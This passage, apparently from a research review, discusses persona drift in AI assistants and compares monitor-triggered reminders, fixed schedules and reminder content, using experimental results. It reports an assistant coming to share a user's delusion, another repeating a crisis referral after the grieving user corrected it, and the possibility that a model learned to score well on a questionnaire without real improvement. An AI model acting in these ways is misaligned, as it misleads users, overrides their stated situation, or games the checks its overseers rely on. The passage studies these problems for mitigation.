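The score declined in every condition. The last column covers the period after turn 8, when the added text could first have an effect. In that period, the control group lost 2.39 points per check and the group with specific instructions lost 0.32. Over the whole conversation, the groups lost 19.9 and 7.7 points, a proportionally smaller difference, because some of the drift happened before any intervention.

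Using the monitor only to decide when to repeat a fixed text was not clearly better than using the schedule. One reason is that the alarm could go off only after the student had already drifted. It also went off at nearly every opportunity, with a median of four or five messages out of a possible five, so the experiment hardly tested a selective monitor. A higher threshold might reduce the number of messages, but it would also let more drift build up before the alarm went off.

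The 87% is weaker evidence than it looks. The monitor model knew which symptoms had changed, and the final score counted those same symptoms, so the instructions may have taught the student to do well on the questionnaire without making the character more convincing. The specific instructions also differed from the other texts in several ways at once, and the researchers did not test them on a fixed schedule. They describe this comparison as exploratory.

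### What should a reminder contain?

Ding and colleagues' experiments with coding agents also suggest that content matters. They inserted a short exchange, about 78 tokens long, in which the user reminded the model that it was an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences and showed it how to return a bare one-line command. They then asked their usual questions about the model itself. These are the average scores for Claude Sonnet 5 in ten sessions, where 3 is fully assistant-like:

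| Inserted text | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.54 |
| An unrelated exchange with the same structure, three versions | 1.90–2.16 |
| The reminder and demonstration | 2.91 |
| The same instructions without the demonstration, at the start and again before the question | 2.99 |

Even an unrelated exchange improved the score somewhat, so part of the effect was a general reset. The reminder improved the score much more, but it included a statement that the model had no preferences, which nearly gave away the answer to the test.

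Its two parts fixed different problems. The sentence about being an assistant, tested alone, restored the answers about preferences, but models followed the one-line format only about 30% of the time. With the demonstration alone, they followed the format about 95% of the time, but their answers about preferences stayed as drifted as before. With both parts, compliance was at least 93% and the answers recovered too.

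The reminder still worked 100 messages later, while a restatement of the session's original goal lost most of its effect. Leins and colleagues deleted each message after one reply, and under the fixed schedule the student's score fell by about five points between checks with no new message. The two experiments measured different things, but they suggest that leaving a correction in the conversation is better than deleting it.

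A drift score is therefore less useful than a description of what has changed. An operator who sees only a score of 0.8 can write little more than "remember your role". In the electrician's conversation, an operator who was told that the assistant had stopped offering ordinary explanations for the dips and now treated the letters as a real message could tell it to return to the electrical explanations and take the daughter's concern seriously. A probe could raise the alarm and a language model could write the description, much as in a cascade.

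Nobody has shown that such an instruction would work on an assistant that has come to share a user's delusion. Shnaidman's stronger instructions to ignore the user's pressure usually failed, and Leins and colleagues' student had nobody arguing against the persona. If the next reply still shows drift, the operator needs a fallback ready, such as a fresh summary or a person.

### Users in distress

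Therapy-like conversations cause some of the strongest persona drift, so many corrections will happen when the user is upset. A sudden refusal or a return to a formal tone could feel like rejection. There is little direct evidence on this, but two studies describe related problems.

In a test conversation from *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026), a grieving user explains that they are not going to hurt themselves and only mean that the house is too quiet. The assistant repeats its crisis referral word for word, and the judge criticises it for treating grief as an emergency after the user had corrected it. A monitor that reacts to alarming words could repeatedly cause this kind of false alarm.

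*What Users Cannot See* (2026) compared the default style of emotional support with replies in the style of a friend or a therapist. Friend-style replies were 0.35 standard deviations more soothing than the default, and therapist-style replies were 0.48 more soothing. Friend-style replies were also more likely than the default to endorse the user's view of the situation, while therapist-style replies were less likely to endorse it and more likely to offer another way of looking at it. Neither study measured how distressed people fare after an abrupt refusal or change of tone, but the second suggests that a model can stop agreeing with a user without becoming cold.

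On turn ten, the electrician's assistant could have kept the friendly tone it used for the spreadsheet and told him it was a good idea to see a doctor, as his daughter wanted.
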